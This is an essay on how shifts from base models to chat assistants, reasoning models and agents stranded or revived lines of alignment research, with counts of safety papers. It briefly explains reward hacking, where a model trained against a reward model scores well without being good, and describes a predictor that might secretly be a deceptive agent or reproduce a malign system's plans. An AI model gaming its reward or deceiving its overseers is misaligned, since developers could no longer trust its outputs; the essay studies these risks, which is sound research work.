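# Shifts in How Language Models Are Built, and the Alignment Research They Stranded or Revived

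## From base models to agents, and what it means for research to be stranded

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes by repeating this step. Alignment research is the work of getting these models to do what their developers and users intend, and finding out when they don't. Much of it consists of experiments on particular models, so the results depend on what those models are like and how companies trained them.

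The leading language models began the decade as base models, which only continue a text. They became chat assistants in 2022, reasoning models in late 2024 and agents in 2025, but the name "language model" has hardly changed. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) compared the models that papers at the main language-processing conferences mentioned between 2020 and 2023. For conferences three years apart, the overlap was only 24% to 31%. The term had come to cover a mostly different set of systems even before the first reasoning model came out.

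Researchers often call such changes paradigm shifts, using "paradigm" loosely to mean a dominant way of building models. The word has the same sense here, which is much less than the historian of science Thomas Kuhn meant by it.

### Base models

The landmark is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which made it ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. It was trained only to predict the next token. GPT-3 was notable because users could give it a task without retraining it. They put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished one, and the model completed the pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 71.2% with examples.

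This training does not distinguish questions from other text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a chat model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

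An alignment researcher in 2020 was therefore studying a text predictor that could imitate almost any kind of author and whose training signal was the text itself. Access to the model was limited because OpenAI (2020) kept GPT-3 on its own servers. In June it opened a private beta of an API, through which approved customers could send text and receive a continuation. It chose an API because it wanted revenue, thought the models were too large for most people to run, and wanted to be able to cut off misuse. Tens of thousands of people applied to its programme for academics, which began with a very limited number of researchers. In September OpenAI (2020) announced that it would also license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

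### Chat assistants

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It was trained with an already public method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

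They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, with about 13,000 prompts in all. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, to score outputs in place of a person. It takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts those numbers until the gaps between them match the contractors' choices:

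$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning, and an output that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance.

In the last step the model answered about 31,000 prompts for which no human label existed. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the model toward whatever maximised

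$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model that had only imitated the demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as $\pi$ drifts from $\pi_0$. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, and a model trained hard enough to maximize its score will find outputs that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

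The signal was noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Still, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) used the same methods and added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. Researchers were now studying a character in a dialogue, which had its own manner and refused some requests. The training signal had moved from text to people's judgement of text. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness of this signal, writing that during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth" and that ChatGPT was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Anyone with a web browser could now question the newest model for free, though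 at first only by chatting with it.

### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Users had been prompting models to write such text since early 2022. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to reason this way by large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, with one attempt at each. The company's previous model averaged 12%. OpenAI disclosed little about the training.

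The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and awarded points for being right. The model earned further points for placing its reasoning between the required markers. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Each attempt's reward $r_i$ then became an advantage relative to the rest of its group:

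$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, ignoring formatting points. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the 16 attempts are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

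Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. In DeepSeek's first experiment, it raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length.

DeepSeek used no reward model for these problems, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit one during long training. For the finished R1, the company did train reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, since longer use risked reward hacking. Another DeepSeek model, not people, made the preference comparisons behind the helpfulness scores.

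So automatic checks had replaced human opinion as the training signal for the most valued skills. Researchers now studied pages of working as well as the model's reply, and the working interested safety researchers because it might show how the model had reached its answer.

Whether outsiders could read a model's reasoning depended on the company. OpenAI showed users a summary written by a model and kept the raw text to itself, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a desire to leave the reasoning untouched so that it could monitor it. DeepSeek put the whole model online for anyone to download. Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, disclosed neither the training data nor the training method. Reasoning models were by then so common that the programmer Simon Willison could name only two big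 model families without one, Mistral's and Meta's (Willison 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*).

### Agents

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools and acting over many steps. A user sets a task, and the model writes a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until it reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the steps, from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed their order in advance.

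Programming was the first big use of agents, because a model can run its code and use the results to correct its mistakes. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents that run the code they write, fix the errors and experiment until something works.

No single release marks the shift to agents as clearly as ChatGPT marks the earlier shift. The start-up Cognition's coding agent Devin entered private testing in March 2024 and solved about 14% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025. On 16 April, OpenAI (2025) released the models o3 and o4-mini and a coding agent called Codex CLI. Gleave (2025) reports in *AI in 2025* that the best models solved 74% of SWE-bench by that November. Gleave warns that benchmarks can mislead, but adds that entire teams, including non-technical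 staff, were now using coding agents. Lambert dates the shift to agents to 2025 and the matching shift in training, toward reinforcement learning over many rounds of action, to 2026.

Agents gave researchers sequences of actions to study. In InstructGPT's training, an episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. An agent's early steps, by contrast, change what it encounters later. For example, if it deletes a file, it can't use that file in later steps. Its behaviour also depends on the tools and the harness, so a researcher who examines only the model is studying part of the system.

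The training signal changed less. It still came largely from outcomes, but those outcomes now also depended on the model's actions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to use tools and decide when to use them.

Outsiders gained one kind of access, because a developer who runs a coding agent on her own computer can record the commands it issues, and OpenAI published the source code of Codex CLI. But the models stayed on the companies' servers, and for o3 OpenAI again offered summaries of the reasoning.

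### Stranded and revived research

A research line is a body of work that shares a problem, a method and a set of assumptions about the model under study. It is stranded if the work was sound but lost its usefulness because developers replaced the models or training it assumed. It is revived if the work becomes useful again because a later kind of model fits those assumptions better.

Research fades for other reasons too, with much the same visible decline in papers and researchers. Refutation is the easiest to distinguish from stranding, at least in principle. If someone repeats the experiment on the original model and gets a different result, the finding was probably wrong. If the result holds up on the original model but doesn't help much in understanding current ones, the finding is stranded. Researchers leave a solved problem because they have an answer that works on both old and new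 models.

Absorbed research is harder to spot, because people still use it every day but have stopped writing papers about it. Lambert's description of RLHF in March 2026 comes close to this. Human preferences "haven't gone away", he writes, but they are evolving slowly and the industry is focused elsewhere. Sometimes research stops because its funding runs out, even though the models it studies are still in use. A new grant could restart that work within months, but would do little for stranded research.

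Researchers can't always repeat the original experiment. OpenAI has marked o1 as deprecated and retired o1-preview from its API, so outsiders can no longer use the API to check a 2024 result on o1-preview. They will be able to check results on R1 for as long as someone keeps a copy of the model.

The problem, method and findings of a line of research can also be stranded separately. Ouyang and colleagues provide a small example. To give GPT-3 a fair chance against InstructGPT, two of them competed for an hour each to find the best text to put before a user's prompt so that the base model would follow instructions. The text that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score won. It helped, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

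The problem, getting a model to do what the user asks, is as alive for agents as it was for GPT-3. The finding, that this passage beat the others tried on GPT-3, is presumably still true and is no use to anyone with a chat assistant. (One could say that a better technique simply beat it. But the better technique was the new kind of model, and in such cases the two descriptions come to the same thing.)

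Finding the right wording by trial and error is hard to classify as stranded or revived. Nobody now needs it to make a chat assistant follow an instruction, but it came back with agents. While building a coding agent, Anthropic spent more time refining the tools and their descriptions than the overall prompt, and it fixed one recurring mistake by requiring the model to give every file's full path. I think calling this a revival would be generous, because the craft is similar but no longer assumes a model that merely continues text.

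## What counts of published papers show

When a new kind of model strands a line of research, the number of papers on it should fall within a few years, and there should be more papers on a revived line. Both changes should show up in the programmes of the big AI conferences, where much of the field presents its peer-reviewed work.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers at ten of these conferences, mainly to find out whether safety research deals with racism. None of the papers names Black communities in its abstract. The data also show how the mix of safety topics changed between 2020 and 2025.

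### Shares and numbers of safety papers

Silva and Oduro started with 69,290 papers from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. A DeepSeek language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. "Safety" meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A second DeepSeek model reviewed the 3,172 safety papers, removed those that treated safety as a side issue, and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 to a subfield.

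The share of the safety papers on interpretability and understanding, which means working out what goes on inside a model, fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%.

From these percentages one might conclude that new models had stranded nearly all the theory and a good part of interpretability. But Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers in 2020, against 1,282 in 2025. Multiplying each share by the year's total gives the approximate number of papers:

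| Group | 2020 share | 2020 papers | 2025 share | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Everything else | about 9% | 3 | about 7% | about 90 |

The field grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability grew about 22-fold, so its share fell. Agent foundations went from six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025, with 23 in the four years between, or just under six a year. Its total for the six years was 37. Its share of the field fell sharply because its output stayed roughly flat while the field grew.

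The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly flat while the total accepted at the ten conferences grew from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so the field's share fell from about 9 papers in every 10,000 to 4. Nearly everyone who entered safety research in these years chose another area, and theorists and their critics disagree about why.

The early percentages are also unreliable because they are based on few papers. In 2020, a single paper accounted for about three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark the shares for any year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Only 126 papers date from 2021 and 2022 combined.

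The counts also contain sorting errors. Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, re-sort a sample of the papers. The two models put 85% of them in the same group of subfields. That agreement is good enough to compare interpretability with attacks on models, where the counts are in the hundreds, but a handful of mistakes could halve or double the count for agent foundations.

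The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most candidates pass. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. One of the paper's authors read the 34 disputed cases and agreed with the original model in 29. Nobody checked the cases where both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the count.

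In the group that grew most, the largest subfield over the six years is red-teaming, with 422 papers, in which researchers attack a model to find out how it fails. Alignment training is second, with 398, and makes up all of what Silva and Oduro call capability control. They link the growth of both to the release of chat models. This makes sense, because a base model doesn't refuse requests, so there is little point in devising a prompt to trick it out of refusing. Here the count does fit the idea that a new kind of model created demand for a kind of research.

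### How the definition changes the total

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, and their total depends heavily on that choice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for papers containing any of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords. That is well above the 2,182 in Silva and Oduro's count, even though the data stop before the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

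The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller include general work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that the broader count had classified as safety and found that the first DeepSeek model had classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

The broader definition would give a larger number of papers in 2020 and probably show slower growth afterward. Neither definition is wrong, but the narrower one leaves out robustness research on image classifiers, which was a standard part of the safety agenda before large language models became dominant. A count based on today's idea of safety will tend to miss older lines of research that no longer fit it, and those are the lines most likely to be stranded.

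### The same years in language research

The number of safety papers grew during a much larger shift toward research on language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked the topics of 80,814 papers at five conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, "large language models" was a topic of 5 papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Across all five conferences, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022. In 2025, 3,720 did, almost one paper in five.

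Older topics declined without disappearing. Neural machine translation peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has stayed flat since 2022. The label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, after which the broader label "large language models" replaced it. The topic had mostly just changed its name, so a count of labels would wrongly show it disappearing.

Khanbayov and Kurban also report the number of papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal algorithms. It rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, or from 0.1% to 0.5% of all papers at the five conferences. So interpretability took a growing share of AI research while its share of safety research shrank.

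A steady count can also hide a change in what researchers study. Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that the proportion of papers at the main language-processing conferences that mentioned language models rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% in late 2023. Over roughly the same period, the family of models built on BERT, which Google released in 2018, fell from 55% to 25% of all mentions of specific models, while the GPT family rose from 5% to 30%.

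Researchers switched away from BERT and its relatives at different speeds. These models fell from 56% to 19% of model mentions in the quarter of papers that used the term "language model" most, but stayed above 40% in the quarter that used it least, where the model is often just a tool for some other job. An old model can therefore keep appearing in new papers for years after the people who study language models have moved on.

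*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern that helps in reading these numbers. It draws on interviews with 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Interviewees who had lived through earlier changes said that each new method sets off a wave of "exploit" work, in which people apply it to every task they can find. This work is quick and likely to succeed, and many of them thought little of it. Once the easy results run out, an "explore" wave follows, in which researchers look for the method's flaws and study its biases, cost and inner workings.

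The recent counts fit this pattern fairly well. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers began to grow rapidly a couple of years after ChatGPT, about when an explore wave would be due. Some of the surge in red-teaming may be exploit work, since each new chat model is a new target. That part could shrink quickly even if nothing has gone wrong.

Some interviewees also worried that the field now crowds onto one approach until "everything else gets abandoned". One said that reviewers punish papers that depart from the current method. If so, a count of accepted papers will exaggerate any decline, because it leaves out rejected work. Twenty-six interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and other interviewees who complained about reviewing mainly objected that so many reviewers are now junior.

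### Counting research agendas

Conference counts miss a lot of AI safety work because it never goes to a conference. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, covers some of this work. It lists papers and blog posts together under research agendas, such as "chain of thought monitoring" or "debate". An agenda is close to a research line.

The difference in coverage is large. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception in six years at their ten conferences. Arb lists 20 outputs from a single year for its two agendas on testing models for deception and scheming. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints, company reports, and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where papers that test models would naturally appear.

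The 2025 review contains about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. But Arb Research says it also searched harder, and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. These figures measure different things, so they don't establish how fast safety research is growing.

Counting agendas over time is even harder, because the difference between one year's list and the next would mostly reflect changes in classification. The 2025 review lists about 70 agendas, but many were split or merged while it was being compiled, and it describes its classification as specific to that year. It also has a new top-level division, between methods that look only at a model's behaviour and methods that look inside the model. The previous review separated controlling models from understanding them.

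Arb puts inactive agendas in what it calls the Graveyard, the part most relevant to stranded research. For most agendas without new public work, Arb asked the people involved whether it had missed anything. This check gives better evidence of inactivity than a missing keyword, but it doesn't show whether an agenda ended because the models changed, the money ran out or the idea failed.

The lists are rough, as the word "shallow" in the title indicates. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the topics. Two of the 34 items listed for testing models' capabilities appear twice.

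### Papers about models that companies have already replaced

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how old the models are in papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Counts of topics don't show this. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 with relevant keywords. Of these, 18,574 evaluated a language model.

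They scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. They compared the models in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of its tests. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year.

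This is partly due to delay, because the tested model was already old, and partly due to authors choosing a cheaper version when the same company offered a stronger one. Gringras and Salahshoor did not find out why authors did so, though cost and access are obvious possibilities.

The headline figure is probably high. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text gave the date of testing, so the dates for most papers are estimates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the overall figure. Either the estimated dates inflate the gap, or authors who record dates also tend to use newer models. Papers with stated dates and papers with estimated dates both tested models behind the frontier, but the difference between a gap of 3 points and one of 10 is important.

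Many recent models let the user turn reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, such a model answers much as a chat assistant does. Among papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts specified which setting was used. Readers of the other papers can't tell which kind of model a finding is about, so they can't judge whether a later change has stranded it.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. This makes an old result look current. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis has no reason to suspect that the result came from a small model with its reasoning switched off.

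Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the experiments. They know how far the tested models were from the frontier, but they acknowledge that they don't know how many of the conclusions would change on a newer model. A weak model's failure on a legal exam may well disappear with the next release, while a finding about how doctors respond to confident wrong answers might hold for much longer.

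These studies also didn't examine alignment research, which may lag less behind new models. Alignment papers are usually about the models themselves, and Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that papers focused on language models switched to new ones fastest. Still, academic alignment researchers face the same publication delays as other academics and many of the same limits on money and access.

### Papers that find their readers late

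A revived research line should leave another trace, in the form of old papers that people suddenly start citing. Bibliometricians call a paper with this history a sleeping beauty. Qing Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a coefficient to measure it:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\left(\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t + c_0\right) - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}$$

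Here $c_t$ is the number of citations a paper receives in year $t$ after publication, and $t_m$ is the year in which it receives the most. The part in large brackets is a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak. For each year, the formula takes the number of citations by which the paper falls below the line and divides it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. A paper that receives few citations for many years before a high peak therefore gets a high score.

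A hypothetical paper from 2022 receives 2, 1, 2 and 14 citations in its first four years. A straight line from the first year's count to the fourth's passes through 2, 6, 10 and 14. The paper is 5 citations below the line in its second year and 8 below in its third. Dividing each gap by that year's citations gives 5/1 = 5 and 8/2 = 4, which add up to a $B$ of 9. A paper with 2, 6, 10 and 14 citations would follow the line exactly and score 0, although it reached the same peak.

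Ke and colleagues applied the coefficient to 22 million papers and found a continuous range of scores, with no natural cut-off above which a paper counts as a sleeping beauty. One of the highest scores went to a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which attracted little attention for decades.

Alignment research on large language models is too new to have produced histories like that. While a paper's citations are still rising, its peak is always the latest year, so each new year changes the whole calculation. If the invented paper gets 30 citations in its fifth year, $B$ rises from 9 to about 15.6, even though the counts for its first four years haven't changed.

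Citation counts can also rise just because the field grows. If one in every 80 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count had cited a particular older paper each year, that paper's citations would have risen from 2 in 2023 to 16 in 2025 with no change in its standing. Dividing each year's citations by the number of papers published that year could correct for this, but the count has only 34 papers for 2020, so a single citation would change that year's rate by about three percentage points.

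The coefficient also misses one of the patterns that matter most for stranded and revived work. A paper may be popular at first, drop out of use when the models change, and then partly recover when a later kind of model suits it better. Its yearly citations might run 14, 2, 1, 10. The peak falls in the year of publication, so the sum has only one term and $B$ is 0, the same as for the paper that grew steadily. The coefficient can detect a revival only if yearly citations rise above their original peak.

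### Usefulness, unpublished work and cause

Even a perfect count of papers would not show which ones are useful. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, after negative results on practical tasks. Arb Research includes those results in its list. The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability nearly quadrupled that same year. Researchers may have had good reasons to carry on, or they may have started their papers before the news came out.

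Paper counts can also understate how much work is being done, since people can go on using a method after they stop writing about it, as Lambert describes for human preference data. Arb's staffing estimates suggest how large this effect could be. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by training or steering its outputs. Its two entries under that name list a total of 18 outputs, while red-teaming has 57 outputs and an estimated staff of over 100. The staffing figures are rough guesses, but they don't support the idea that the number of papers is proportional to the amount of work.

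Much of the work missing from counts of published papers is done inside companies, which have few reasons to publish the safety methods they tried and dropped. If a company takes over a line of research and stops publishing on it, the count falls just as it would if the research had ended. Arb uses only public information, so it describes its coverage as off by an unknown amount.

The counts show when topics grew, but they can't isolate the cause because several things changed at once. Safety papers jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after chat assistants spread. But governments and companies also began to treat AI safety as a serious subject in 2023, and funding and researchers followed. Interpretability research doesn't require a chat assistant, yet it grew about 22-fold. The shift to chat assistants might explain why work on attacking and restraining models grew even faster.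 It is a weaker explanation for the growth of the whole field, unless ChatGPT's fame drew people in. Khanbayov and Kurban studied far more papers but did not examine the causes of growth.

Timing limits the evidence further. Most papers at the largest 2025 conferences were submitted between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For many, the experiments were finished before DeepSeek published R1, and few could have used the coding agents that arrived in 2025. The counts therefore mostly cover the move from base models to chat assistants, and so far provide little evidence about reasoning models or agents.

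## Case history: research on base models after chat assistants arrived

Between late 2021 and early 2023, alignment researchers developed four lines of work on base models. ChatGPT came out near the end of that period. Each line lost its use because it assumed something about the model that RLHF then changed, a cause that paper counts can't show. By 2026, researchers had picked up parts of all four again.

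### An assistant made from a prompt

In late 2021, the easiest way to make a base model act as an assistant was to show it transcripts of one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of each user's request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the method relied on a base model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it is given. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much planning, before the team had any tests to optimize for.

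Prompted models often avoided harmful replies, even though none of the prompt's conversations showed the assistant turning down a dangerous request. The prompt made small models worse at writing code, apparently by confusing them, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at it. Larger models produced more toxic text than small ones without the prompt, but seemed to produce less with it.

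A long prompt uses up space in the text a model can read at once, so Askell and colleagues also trained its effect into the model, a method they called context distillation. If $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the prompt and $X$ some other text, the new model $p_\theta$ learns to minimise

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The new model therefore learns to behave without the prompt as the old one did with it. Training on the 14 conversations would have a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 gives 64 a probability near 1 of coming next, while a model trained on that list doesn't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new document. Distillation lost little, as contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about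 53% of the time.

RLHF made the 14-conversation prompt from Askell and colleagues unnecessary. InstructGPT had already beaten a carefully prompted GPT-3, and from ChatGPT onward, chat models came already trained to act as assistants. Askell and colleagues had warned that prompt design might not carry over once developers also used reinforcement learning, and that a prompt might only make a model copy an honest-seeming manner from its training data. Their aim, a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, still became a common description of what chat training is for. Context distillation also remained usable, because it works on any model that responds to a prompt.

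### A simulator of characters

Askell and colleagues treated the prompt as a baseline for better methods to beat. The essay "Simulators", posted in 2022 by a writer known as janus, offered a theory of why the prompt worked. According to janus, training on text produces a simulator that can write as many different characters. Some of these characters have goals, but janus held that the goals belong to the characters rather than to the simulator. GPT-3 could write one document arguing for a policy and another arguing against it, so there was little point in asking which side GPT-3 was on.

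Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out a plan along these lines in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Conditioning a predictor means giving it an opening that makes useful text the most likely continuation. With a strong enough predictor, the opening might be the first page of a successful safety paper written some years in the future, and the model would write the rest.

They also described how this could go wrong. The predictor might really be a deceptive agent, or its text might be dangerous even though it was predicting a human author. And a more ambitious request means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Some invented numbers make the last point clearer. Suppose the predictor expects 1 in 1,000 future papers to come from a malign superintelligence, which would write a brilliant-looking plan half of the time. Human authors manage one in 10,000 attempts. Once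 the opening specifies a brilliant plan, the probability that the malign system wrote it is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.83$$

The predictor would then probably write whatever the malign system would have written.

The conditioning plan needed a pure predictor, and companies stopped offering one as their leading product. Someone who wants help with a safety plan now asks a chat assistant, so conditioning in this sense is stranded as a method for today's leading models.

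The theory held up better than the plan because it also applied to chat assistants. The blogger Scott Alexander had assumed that ChatGPT was no longer a simulator. He explains in *Janus simulators* that another blogger, nostalgebraist, helped change his mind by describing ChatGPT as GPT simulating one character, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this reading, RLHF determined which character GPT simulates, but GPT was still a simulator.

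### Preferences built into pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which produces a base model. RLHF comes afterwards. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) objected to this order in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A developer who trains a model on internet text and then suppresses the bad parts is trying to make it forget what it learned, and large models are quite resistant to forgetting.

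"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared five ways of using feedback during pretraining, using small models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The best was conditional training. An automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of text but also learned to tell them apart. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Leaving out the bad documents also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

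A model that received feedback throughout training leaked less personal information than one that received it only in the second half, scoring 0.0013 on a leakage test compared with 0.0018. It was also much harder to attack, taking ten rounds of adversarial prompts to reach the score that a late-feedback model had after one.

This comparison has a large gap because Korbak and colleagues never tested pretraining with feedback against a good version of RLHF, the technique that companies adopted. They tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which is close to RLHF, but left it out because it did worse in their experiments than supervised methods. Their models were also too small to be useful assistants.

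RLHF gave companies a reason to ignore the result without contradicting it, because they could revise the last stage of training far more cheaply than they could repeat pretraining. Some companies did try changing pretraining. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity by adding markers to a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data. This line of research is better described as neglected than stranded, since chat assistants still begin with pretraining and what they learn there remains a problem.

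### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Askell and colleagues counted this as part of honesty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to estimate whether they knew an answer before giving one. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, though the estimates were less well calibrated there.

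Prediction training encourages calibration for a simple reason. Suppose that after some question the right answer is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and a model gives A the probability $p$. Its average prediction loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Now reward the model with one point for each right answer instead. Its average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy is always to say A, and the 70% disappears from the model's output probabilities.

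Kadavath and colleagues left open how their results would carry over to models with objectives other than imitating human writing. OpenAI partly answered this in its GPT-4 report, which found that post-training (everything after pretraining, including RLHF) had damaged the model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the general pattern, even where accuracy improves. It also blames benchmarks, because most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

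A bigger, newer model can still be better calibrated than an older one. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it assigned an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. But this compares two generations of models, so it doesn't show how much calibration either lost in post-training.

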